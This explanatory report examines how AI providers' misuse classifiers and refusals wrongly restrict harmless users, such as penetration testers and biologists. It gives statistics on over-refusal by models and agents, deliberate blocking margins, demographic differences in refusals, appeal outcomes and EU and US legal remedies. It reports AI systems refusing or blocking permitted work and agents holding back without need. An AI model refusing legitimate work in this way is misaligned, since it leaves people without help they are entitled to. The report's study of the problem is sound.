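Some prediction models were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes, yet predicted substantially different chances for those whose outcomes were unknown. When the researchers trained their own model to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes. The experts may still have been right about the other patients, because the two groups differed, but there is no way to check. A provider is slightly better off, since it can sometimes ask a refused user for more information.

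Reviewers of the tester's conversation would have less information than those doctors did. In its description of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic acknowledges that context separates legitimate from harmful work of the riskier kinds: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" A conversation may not include either of those facts.

When intent isn't visible in a message, a classifier of intent is harder to train as well as to check. In the heart study by Schubert and colleagues, models trained to detect heart problems visible on an electrocardiogram still worked reasonably well on untested patients, with AUCs between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which may leave no trace on the recording, had an AUC of 0.310, so it tended to score patients with the condition lower than patients without it. Similarly, a message shows whether the sender is asking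 for a working exploit, but often not whether they have a contract with the hospital. A provider can therefore train a fairly reliable classifier of what people ask for, but it can't expect the same reliability from a classifier of what they intend, which determines whether a flagged user is a false positive.

Schubert and colleagues also pointed out that a missed heart problem doesn't always lead to serious trouble within 30 days, and that such trouble can have other causes. Later behaviour is a flawed label for whether an AI user is harmful for the same two reasons. An attacker may do nothing suspicious for a month, and the tester goes back to the login server on Thursday because that is her job.

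Verified occupation would help her more than anything else in the table. But the people in Anthropic's five biology cases were scientists, so a provider that treated a scientific job as proof that a user is harmless would have cleared all of them.

### Using the classifier's verdict as the label

The easiest substitute is the classifier's own verdict. If a provider records everyone it flagged as malicious and everyone else as harmless, its false-positive rate will be zero by definition. That rate doesn't measure how often harmless users are flagged, just as the fairness gap among accepted borrowers didn't measure how fair the lending was.

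Shen and colleagues describe older medical studies that counted patients as having a bad outcome if they died after doctors withdrew life support. Models trained on those labels mostly learned to predict when doctors withdraw life support, and learned much less about which patients could have recovered. A misuse classifier trained on past bans would likewise learn to predict which users the provider used to ban.

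*BioFirewall* (2026), which tested whether AI models could screen genetic and protein sequences for danger, shows how much the choice can matter. Some models refused to examine some of the sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8 percent of the toxins and 37.6 percent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4 and 6.6 percent. The researchers scored the results once without the refusals and once counting each refusal as a warning of danger. The measured share of dangerous sequences that the models caught differed by a factor of about ten between the two methods.

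A refusal in that test was some evidence that a sequence was dangerous, because the models refused toxins more often. But it didn't show that the model had examined the sequence. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rejected one harmless sequence because it contained invalid letters. A provider that recorded this as attempted misuse would be penalizing the user for a typing error.

Using the provider's rules as the label is a subtler form of the same problem. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, the classifiers should block penetration testing, the hospital tester's profession, until the company has better ways to recognise trustworthy users. Blocking her is therefore correct under the rules, but a false positive given the facts about her. A provider that measures errors against its own rules could report a very low error rate while turning away every penetration tester who asks for help.

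### Rare misuse and false alarms

Even a very good detector will mostly flag harmless people if misuse is rare enough. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 90 percent of malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Among a million users, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. The detector flags

0.90 × 100 = 90 malicious users and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless ones.

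Of the 10,089 people it flags, 90 deserve it, or about 1 in 112. In general, if *π* is the base rate, *s* the share of malicious users that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless users that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged users who are malicious is

*πs* / [*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Catching more attackers barely raises the share of flagged users who are attackers. Even if a detector caught all 100, only 1 in 101 flagged users would be an attacker. Reducing the false flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would help far more, raising the share to 1 in 12. For half of flagged users to be attackers, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.009 percent of harmless users, or about one in 11,000.

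Developers can easily miss this if they test a detector on a dataset where half the users are malicious. In that test, 99 percent of the users the same detector flagged would be malicious. Neither that figure nor the precision OpenAI measured for its Codex monitor on deliberately hard cases can be applied to ordinary traffic.

A second, equally accurate check would flag far fewer harmless people if its errors were independent of the first one's. Requiring both checks to agree would leave 81 malicious people and 100 harmless ones flagged, but would miss 19 malicious people instead of 10. The real improvement would be smaller, because a second classifier that reads the same messages will tend to make the same mistakes about the same testers. With the first check alone, 111 of every 112 flagged people are harmless. A delay of a few seconds may be acceptable at that error rate, but a ban would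 be hard to defend.

### Error rates in production

The lowest published figures come from a provider's own traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newer system for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons flagged 0.05 percent of real traffic. An earlier version had refused 0.38 percent.

These are shares of all traffic, and nobody verified which flags were mistakes. The system flagged no more than 5 exchanges in 10,000, so at most that many can have been wrongly flagged. If only 1 exchange in 10,000 deserved a flag, at least four-fifths of the flags were wrong, but if 4 in 10,000 did, the share of wrong flags could be as low as one-fifth. Outsiders can do this calculation without labels, but they need the base rate of exchanges that deserve a flag, which nobody has published.

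A low flag rate per exchange can become a high rate per person. If everyone faced the same 0.05 percent risk of being flagged in each exchange, someone with 1,000 exchanges a year would have a 39 percent chance of at least one flag. At 0.38 percent, the chance would be 98 percent. This is one reason a provider that never lets flags expire will eventually have flags on record for most of its heavy users.

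Some harmless users are more likely to be flagged than others. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described the earlier system, reported that its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 26.05 percent of those in GPQA, a much harder set. The second rate is nearly 70 times the share of ordinary traffic that the system refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, so limited ability was at least part of the cause. But a working chemist asks more questions like the hard ones than the average user does, and so would be flagged more often.

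Some false positives are deliberate. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked their technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also increased the number of harmless requests flagged during ordinary coding and debugging.

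At first, the margin covered nearly all of biology. In the unsigned test from June, Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 from high-school biology and 11 of the 15 about viruses. They blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and the older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the true block rate for high-school biology could have been as low as about 78 percent.

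Professional testers had similar trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index to a weaker model, and Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity. Yet the 15 exam questions on computer security in the unsigned test caused no trouble. The questions were presumably of different kinds, so a single error rate for "cybersecurity" doesn't mean much.

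In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced new classifiers that sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model in the company's tests. If the new classifiers still catch what they should, roughly 85 of every 100 earlier switches to the weaker model were unnecessary. Anthropic didn't publish the false-positive rate before or after the change.

Anthropic seems to measure how often it flags harmless requests. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, its help page about the Opus 5 models, says that the company charges for some requests even if it blocks them before any answer appears. These requests fall into the three categories, including biology, where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. Cybersecurity isn't one of the three, so its false-positive rate was apparently higher by Anthropic's own figures.

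These rates are all per request or per exchange, not per user. A switch to another model may not be recorded on the user's account, and no provider has said how many wrongly flagged requests it takes, on average, for a user to be wrongly restricted.

### Error rates in false-refusal tests

Researchers outside the companies can't see accounts or flags, but they can send harmless requests and count the refusals. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design tasks with nearly identical wording. In each set, one task involved an ordinary human protein, another a protein from a fairly dangerous microbe, and the third a toxin or a protein from an especially dangerous organism. They sent each task five times to 19 models in May 2026. The table gives the refusal rates for six of the models.

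| Model | Ordinary human proteins | Toxins and most dangerous organisms |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Refusals of the harmless tasks more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while refusals of the riskiest tasks were already at 100 percent and couldn't rise. Grok 4.20 shows that a model can refuse much of the riskier material without refusing ordinary work. It also refused every time on a separate set of 15 overtly harmful requests. That set is small, though, and a system that must withstand determined jailbreakers might need a wider margin.

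Weidener and colleagues count refusals in the right-hand column as successes, but they wrote those tasks as legitimate research too, so the column isn't simply a count of correct refusals. One task asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. Their label describes the protein, so nobody can tell from it what the researcher intends. They work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and say they have run into such refusals themselves, which may have influenced their choice of tasks.

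Almost all of the Claude refusals contained the same general explanation, company safety policy, which suggests that they came from a filter with a few standard messages rather than from the model's judgement of each case. The company could replace such a filter without changing the model, and the rates would then change.

For security work, the best measured rate is still the 12.2 percent of legitimate defensive requests that Campbell and colleagues' older models refused. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a broader test of AI agents, found a similar lean towards caution. It gave agents 106 workplace situations in which they had to go ahead with an action or hold back. Across 30 combinations of model and settings, agents held back in 28.1 percent of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in only 1.0 percent of those where they should have held back. Nearly half of the situations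 were designed to provoke excessive caution, so the first figure is higher than it would be in ordinary work. The test also measured caution about actions, not suspicion of the person giving the instructions.

### Does it matter who is asking?

If two people send the same harmless request, a model may refuse only one of them. In 2024, Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra gave GPT-3.5 invented biographies of its users. It refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the supposed user was young, female or Asian-American. Even the American football team that a user supported could affect how often it refused. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but later studies have found similar effects in other models.

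*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) asked two small open models to complete sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user claimed to be a black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Alibaba's Qwen 3 never refused. Google's Gemma 3 had a refusal rate 7.5 percentage points higher for the black user than for the white one, and 1.8 points lower for the Singaporean than for the white one.

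Only 38 of the 1,743 refusals were outright. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt, and some of those may have happened only because the prompt was an unfinished sentence. The white user got the most outright refusals (15), but the black user got the most evasions (630), so he still had more trouble getting an answer than the white user did, whatever the reason.

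In other versions, Haq and Saldías left out the user's biography and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. Out of about 2,200 prompts each, the model gave 116 evasions to the African American version, 95 to the standard one and 16 to the Singaporean one. Only Singaporean English did clearly better than standard English, and African American English did slightly worse. Most of the improvement over the black user's 630 evasions came from leaving out the biography. These counts support a weaker claim than Haq and Saldías's conclusion that dialect acts almost like a jailbreak.

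A model's refusals also don't reliably predict which messages a separate classifier would flag. Haq and Saldías cite earlier research in which automated detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged African American English, even when the writer never mentioned race. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI, warns that safety classifiers often react too strongly to content about marginalised groups. A model could therefore answer a message that the classifier flags.

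Evidence on language is older and more limited. Haq and Saldías summarise work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users whose biographies indicated weak English, little education or an origin outside the United States. These users differed in what they said about themselves, so the findings don't show what happens to people who actually write in another language.

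Other studies ask a model to play a person from a certain group, which makes them less directly relevant to how often harmless users are flagged. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), some models never refused when playing a black person, while others refused up to 40 percent of the time. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 refused to fill in a survey about abortion for 8.1 percent of its white characters and 75.0 percent of those in the racial category "Other". The other models in that study never refused. The results vary so much between models that they suggest quirks of particular models more than a general pattern.

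In a real product, the assistant may already have stored details about a user's background, so the user doesn't have to volunteer them. According to Anthropic's help page, its checks on the Opus 5 models cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so material the user didn't type can trigger a switch to a weaker model. A stored note that someone works in a virology laboratory could, in principle, make an unrelated request look riskier.

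A complaint about Fable 5 is at least consistent with this. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, the disease modeller Mike Famulare reported that Claude Code switched models at the start of essentially every session, including one where he had typed only "hello!". Anthropic put the average at under 5 percent of sessions. The report doesn't establish whether the cause was stored information about his work or an ordinary bug.

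Anthropic also says it is using "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. This could help people with long, clean records, but Anthropic doesn't say what the signals are or whether some groups of users are less likely to have them.

No public study appears to have measured whether persistent account scores, or the restrictions that follow from them, differ between groups. The experiments above cover single requests to models with no account history. When restrictions depend on a threshold, a modest difference per request could become a large one per account. In the earlier example of extra checks, the ordinary scan wrongly flagged 1 percent of the tester's 200 weekly requests, and she reached five flags in about 5 percent of weeks. If the scan wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of another group's requests, equally active members would reach five flags in about 18 percent of weeks.

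## What ways out does a flagged user have?

A harmless user under a restriction can wait for it to end, complain, prove her identity or appeal. Wrongful restrictions persist largely because they stop users from producing evidence in their own favour, so each way out should be judged mainly by whether it gives the provider some of that missing evidence.

### Waiting for the restriction to expire

The expiry of a restriction itself gives the provider no new evidence about the user, but she starts getting answers again, and what she does with them can show that she is harmless. Expiry is therefore enough of a way out for someone flagged once by accident.

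The hospital's tester gains much less, because her next job will raise the same flags and nobody has looked into the first ones.

Expiry is the only way out that requires nothing from the user, so it helps even people who don't know that a provider keeps a score on them. It can't help people with bans or blocked safety identifiers.

### Complaining

A click on OpenAI's thumbs-down button provides almost no evidence about the person, since an attacker whose request fails can click it too. A support request can provide more. In June 2026, OpenAI told people whose "clearly benign or authorized" requests were repeatedly blocked to write in with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID if they had one and a brief description of the task. The tester could use the description to explain that she had been about to repair the login server. OpenAI never saw that part of her work because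 it refused her first question.

But OpenAI also told users to redact the description and leave out proprietary or sensitive information. Its later help page for approved security professionals warns them not to send exploit targets or confidential third-party data unless OpenAI asks. A contract that names the hospital and its server would probably include both. These precautions are sensible, but they limit the tester's first message to claiming that she has a contract, and a thief could make the same claim.

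Anthropic lets users contest a warning by email. It warns companies that use Claude through the API when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds, so a developer may have to explain requests that strangers typed into its app.

People can complain only if they know something has happened. The Codex subscriber whose requests went to a weaker model in February found out by reading the logs, which most people never do. A student using a tutoring app built on OpenAI's models would find it even harder to complain, because they have no OpenAI account to write from and probably can't see the request ID. The app's developer could complain instead, but OpenAI says it can't unblock an individual identifier.

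### Proving who you are

Identity checks and trusted access provide evidence about a user that refusals can't block. OpenAI now calls its trusted access programme for security work Daybreak. OpenAI says that individuals who want to join need an eligible paid plan, stricter login settings and a physical security key (a passkey stored on a phone doesn't count), and may then have to pass an identity check. The work must involve systems that the user owns, operates or has explicit permission to test.

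A passport shows who someone is. Submitting one is also some evidence, though not proof, that they mean no harm, because attackers presumably have more reason than testers to hide their names. A contract would be much better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say whether individual applicants can submit one.

log4j owns the Samsung televisions, so even as a hobbyist with no client to vouch for the work, log4j can at least meet the ownership rule. But applicants have to sign in to the account they want to use, and a ban would presumably prevent that.

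The programme excludes many other people. OpenAI rejects applicants whose identity check shows that they are under 18, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Applicants need acceptable identity documents to pass the check, and they must be able to afford a paid plan and a security key before they can take it. Employees whose companies manage their accounts can't switch on the required login settings, so they depend on their employer to apply through a separate process for organisations.

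The hospital's tester might not qualify for either route. Under the rules of June 2026, an organisation with trusted access could extend it only to approved internal users, not to customers or third parties. If the hospital had access, it apparently couldn't share it with a tester from an outside firm. The rules for biology were narrower. OpenAI mentioned only researchers at approved organisations, so a retired biologist working at home had nowhere to apply.

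A mistaken rejection is also hard to correct. OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff can't override the result or give details of the checks behind it, so an applicant may not know which evidence was missing. Harmless people can also lose access through no fault of their own. After correcting a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed some individuals' access. It apologised and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

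Approved users still face some restrictions. The individual tier, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on OpenAI's Astra models. For those, users need Daybreak Red, which only approved organisations can switch on. Requests from users in either tier can still be blocked, slowed or sent to another model.

### Appealing against a ban

A formal appeal should do best on this test, because a person can reread the conversations and hear the user's explanation. A user banned by Anthropic logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, and the company's safeguards team can then investigate further. People whose organisation's account is on hold can also request a review.

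Banned users can also export their data, which could give them the conversations they need to argue their case. But Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation, so the tester might be unable to download the exchanges she needs to explain.

Anthropic says its appeal form covers suspended and terminated accounts. It doesn't mention the enhanced safety filters there, so a user whose borderline requests keep failing may have nothing to appeal.

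Anthropic publishes the number of bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. The first three rows of the table show these figures for the two most recent periods, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
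| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Reversals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold and the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, but the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. The totals don't show why. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, its reviewers may have become more willing to admit mistakes, or the mix of people it banned may have changed.

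Neither 10.6 percent nor 0.37 percent is Anthropic's error rate, because people decide for themselves whether to appeal. Even if reviewers always decided correctly and all the appeals concerned bans from the same six months, the 42,000 reversals would be consistent with very different error rates. If 1 percent of the 11.4 million bans were wrong, Anthropic wrongly banned 114,000 accounts, and 37 percent of their owners appealed. If 10 percent were wrong, only 3.7 percent of the owners of 1.14 million wrongly banned accounts appealed.

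The second explanation holds only if harmless people appeal about as rarely as everyone else. That could be true even though they have the best case, because a harmless person with a free account can give up and use another assistant, while somebody who makes money from misuse has a reason to try every way to regain access. A provider could find out more by investigating a random sample of bans, including those that nobody contested.

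Anthropic's published totals also combine bans for suspected misuse with bans for opening an account from an unsupported location or breaking its terms of service. A student in an unsupported country who uses Claude for homework may be harmless, but the ban is correct under the rules. If most of the 11.4 million bans were about location, we could learn very little about risk scores from the figures.

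OpenAI's figures for Europe don't show clearly how many complaints succeed for each suspension. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read the company's enforcement spreadsheets. OpenAI counts warnings in the same category as suspensions of service, so a user who got a warning and carried on using the service can appear alongside one who lost access. It also counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content.

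### Reviews without evidence

Social media companies have much more experience with appeals, and their record shows that appeals can go wrong even when an independent reviewer is available. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate. But many of those decisions concerned single posts, which a reviewer can judge much more easily than an account's whole history.

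A user in the EU who loses such a complaint, or skips it, can go to an outside body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* for the year to March 2026. When a user disputes an account suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last piece of content that led to it, then judges whether the platform followed its own rules.

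The process can work well. After TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, the centre obtained the post and found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike from the user's account. Removing the strike matters as much as lifting the suspension, because a remaining strike could count against the user in a later case.

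People sent the centre more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 fell within its remit. By the end of March 2026, it had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150 of those, or under 3 percent. In the vast majority of cases, the platforms could not or would not hand over the content. Some said they couldn't find it, and some sent other material, such as the text of the user's profile.

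If a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default. But the centre's decisions aren't binding, and a default decision contains no finding about whether the user broke the rules, so it gives the platform no new evidence and little reason to change its decision.

Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with the platform in 35 percent of the suspensions it could review. This isn't the error rate for all suspensions, because users chose which ones to dispute and the platforms determined which of those the centre could examine.

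An outside body would have even more trouble reviewing an AI risk score. It may be able to judge a suspension for hate speech from the last post alone, but the tester's restriction is based on twenty flags, and her twentieth request looks much like her first. A reviewer would need her whole record and her explanation of it.

### The right to contest an automated decision

European law gives some flagged users rights that don't depend on a provider's goodwill. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Companies may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person have a human intervene,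 give their point of view and contest the decision.

This would help the tester, because she could show her contract to someone with the power to lift the restriction. But Article 22 probably doesn't cover most restrictions, because their effects aren't significant enough. It might cover a ban that stops a programmer from earning a living, but it is unlikely to cover a slow answer about a holiday rota. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber's deactivation of drivers it suspected of fraud, and found that the human involvement in those decisions was little more than symbolic. A court might reach the same conclusion about a provider that has an employee approve every ban without reading the case.

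The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2023 on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculated the scores and banks decided whom to lend to. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

Similarly, Microsoft calculates its abuse score and the business customer decides whether to suspend the user. A customer that suspends almost everyone above a threshold can't easily argue that the score was only advice. It is less clear which company would then owe the user a hearing, because Microsoft may be processing the data only on the customer's behalf. This question doesn't arise for OpenAI and Anthropic, which score and restrict their own users.

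In its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court considered a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. It held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Sending them a formula isn't enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be.

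Under this ruling, the tester might learn that her account would not have been restricted if she had had three fewer flags. That information would also help an attacker, so a provider would probably refuse to disclose it. The court anticipated such disputes over trade secrets and required a company that wants to withhold the information from the user to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A regulator could therefore examine the threshold even if the user never sees it.

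People who don't know whether they have a score can also use the GDPR's general right of access to ask what personal data a company holds about them. But they have to suspect something first, and the company may withhold details that would reveal its secrets or harm others.

These rules may change under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the package would no longer treat Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The law would instead state that automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. A company could also call an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

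Member states resisted part of this. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft dropped the proposed weakening of Article 22 altogether. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described Article 22 as a right but appears to have brought back the point about contracts. That could make it easier for a provider to justify automated bans as part of its contract with flagged users, though they would keep the right to have a human review the decision afterwards.

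The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations on the final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected Parliament to have one in February. Until the Council and Parliament agree, Article 22 applies in its original form.

### Reasons, complaints and outside reviewers

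The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on restrictions, which vary by type of service. A *hosting service*, which stores information for its users, must give reasons when it suspends an account because of something the user provided. It must state the facts behind the decision and whether it used automated means. An *online platform*, a hosting service that also spreads users' content to the public, must also offer a free complaint system for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and software alone can't decide them. Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe.

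Platforms also have to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Before suspending someone, they must consider the number of illegal items, their share of everything the person posted, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. A provider that applied this rule to risk scores would have to look at harmless requests as well as flagged ones. But the rule doesn't cover the tester, because a question about a login server isn't manifestly illegal content.

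It's unclear where AI assistants fit in this scheme. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the Act's strictest rules. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess the service's risks every year, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* explains. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, so researchers might be able to ask for data on wrongful restrictions. These duties don't give individual users a right to reasons or an appeal.

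Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that most people don't experience ChatGPT as a search engine, and that the status of its chat function is still unsettled. They see a case for including the chat function in the risk assessment as a system related to search.

In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further and argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts. They argue that it also has features of a platform because people can publish custom versions of it, called GPTs. If they are right about prompts, OpenAI would have to give reasons to a user whose account it suspends over a private conversation. The argument for a right to complain is weaker in that case, because nobody else sees the conversation.

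OpenAI already accepts some of these duties. It says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through complaints and outside dispute settlement, but it doesn't specify which decisions. The table shows how these rights seem to differ between its products.

| Product | Likely status | Rights of a restricted user |
|---|---|---|
| GPTs that users publish | Online platform | Reasons, complaint and outside review |
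| Private chats in ChatGPT | Disputed, possibly a hosting service | Reasons, if it is one |
| ChatGPT's search function | Search engine | None specific to the individual |
| Codex and the API | Not among the services OpenAI lists in its report | Unclear |

People who publish a GPT therefore have the strongest rights, while the security tester whose work in Codex led to a restriction may have none under this Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) likewise covers only some aspects of Claude.ai, and Anthropic remarks that the official reporting templates don't always suit such a service.

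The templates matter because the Act requires all but small companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. This duty covers search engines as well as platforms. The reports could eventually show how many users a company wrongly restricted, which is the figure outsiders most need, but a company can comply by reporting an error rate per decision, which wouldn't reveal that number. A rate based on successful complaints would have the same problem as Anthropic's 10.6 percent.

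### The ban on social scoring

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of social scoring, and the ban applies to private companies as well as governments. It covers AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time on the basis of their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A per-user risk score could fit that description. But scoring people is illegal only if it leads to at least one of two kinds of bad treatment:

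- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data arose
- treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the person's behaviour or its gravity.

A provider that slows down an account because of that account's own requests is probably safe on the first condition. This applies even to the tester whose holiday rota was delayed because of her questions about a server, since she used the same service for both. A provider that sold its scores to landlords or employers would clearly not be safe.

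The second condition is more relevant to wrongly flagged people, because a permanent ban based on a few weak flags could be disproportionate, particularly if the provider knew that most people with such flags were harmless. A regulator would have to accept that asking an AI assistant for help counts as social behaviour. It would then need evidence of how often the flags are wrong, which an individual user can't supply from her own case.

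The ban on social scoring has applied since February 2025. EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to postpone other parts of the AI Act, and Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the amendments, which include later dates for the rules on high-risk systems. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk systems, but its list of high-risk uses doesn't include deciding who may use an AI assistant.

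### The United States

American users have fewer rights of this kind. The closest federal model is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets people see and dispute the files that credit bureaus keep on them, and requires lenders to tell applicants when a report contributed to a refusal. The Act generally doesn't apply to a company's records of its own dealings with a customer, so it normally wouldn't cover a provider's internal risk score. It could apply if providers pooled their scores and sold them to businesses that decide on credit, insurance or jobs.

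State law helps a little. Californians can ask a large company for the personal information it holds about them, including inferences, and ask it to correct mistakes, with exceptions. California's newer rules on automated decisions cover fields such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not access to AI assistants. For most American users, the provider's terms and appeal form are the only practical route.

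## How can wrongful exclusion be measured?

Appeals and legal rights help only the people who use them, so a provider can't rely on them to count the harmless users it has shut out. To estimate that number, it needs information about restricted users who never complain. The easiest methods use existing records and don't require the provider to answer anyone it currently refuses, but they depend on assumptions that automated scoring usually violates. To get better evidence, the provider has to rerun refused requests privately or answer some restricted users chosen at random.

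### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Some judges grant bail more readily than others. If a court assigns cases at random, every judge sees roughly the same mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's records show what happened to people whom a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* turned this into a method called *contraction*.

Suppose a provider assigns flagged accounts to human reviewers at random. The most lenient reviewer restricts 100 of her 1,000 accounts, and the provider later investigates the other 900. A strict colleague restricts 300 of 1,000. To test an automated score at the colleague's level of strictness, an analyst ranks the lenient reviewer's 900 open accounts by score and treats the 200 with the highest scores as restricted, bringing the total to 300.

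If 190 of those 200 people turned out to be harmless, the score would have wrongly restricted at least that many. The analyst can also compare the 700 accounts that remain open with the 700 that the colleague left open. If four of the first group and nine of the second turned out to be malicious, the score did better than the colleague without restricting more people. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that Kleinberg and colleagues compared algorithms with bail judges in this way and found that the algorithms could outperform some of the judges.

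Contraction gives no information about the 100 people whom even the lenient reviewer restricted, and it can't test a rule more lenient than hers. The problem is worse when a single threshold applies to everyone, because there is no lenient reviewer. Contraction could work for human decisions, such as OpenAI's reviews of high-risk Codex sessions or Anthropic's handling of appeals, but only for cases that reach a person.

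Comparing reviewers can also mislead if they differ in skill. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example in which three judges each decide whether 1,000 people were negligent, and 600 of them were. The judge who finds the most people liable, 590, wrongly includes 20 careful people. The judge who finds the fewest liable, 510, wrongly includes 180. If a provider's strictest reviewer were also its best, the same comparison would suggest that restricting more accounts excludes fewer harmless users.

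### Filling in the missing labels

A provider could instead guess the missing labels, which statisticians call *imputation*. One approach assumes that if several decision-makers consistently reject a case, the outcome would have been bad. That is reasonable if ten doctors reach the same conclusion independently. But an automated score gives the same result every time it is calculated from the same data, so its consistency is no evidence that it is right. In the earlier example of 5,250 restricted users, this approach would label all 4,950 harmless ones as malicious.

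A provider could also predict the labels of refused users from those of similar users it answered. But many methods of this kind look equally good. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) compared ten ways of handling missing labels for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 1,650 of the 2,676 patients, so nobody could know whether those patients would have recovered. Some methods relied on past medical decisions and others on the opinions of 38 experts.

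The resulting models performed about equally well on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6 percent of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10 percent. A provider that tests its guesses only on users it answered would also have trouble choosing between those guesses.

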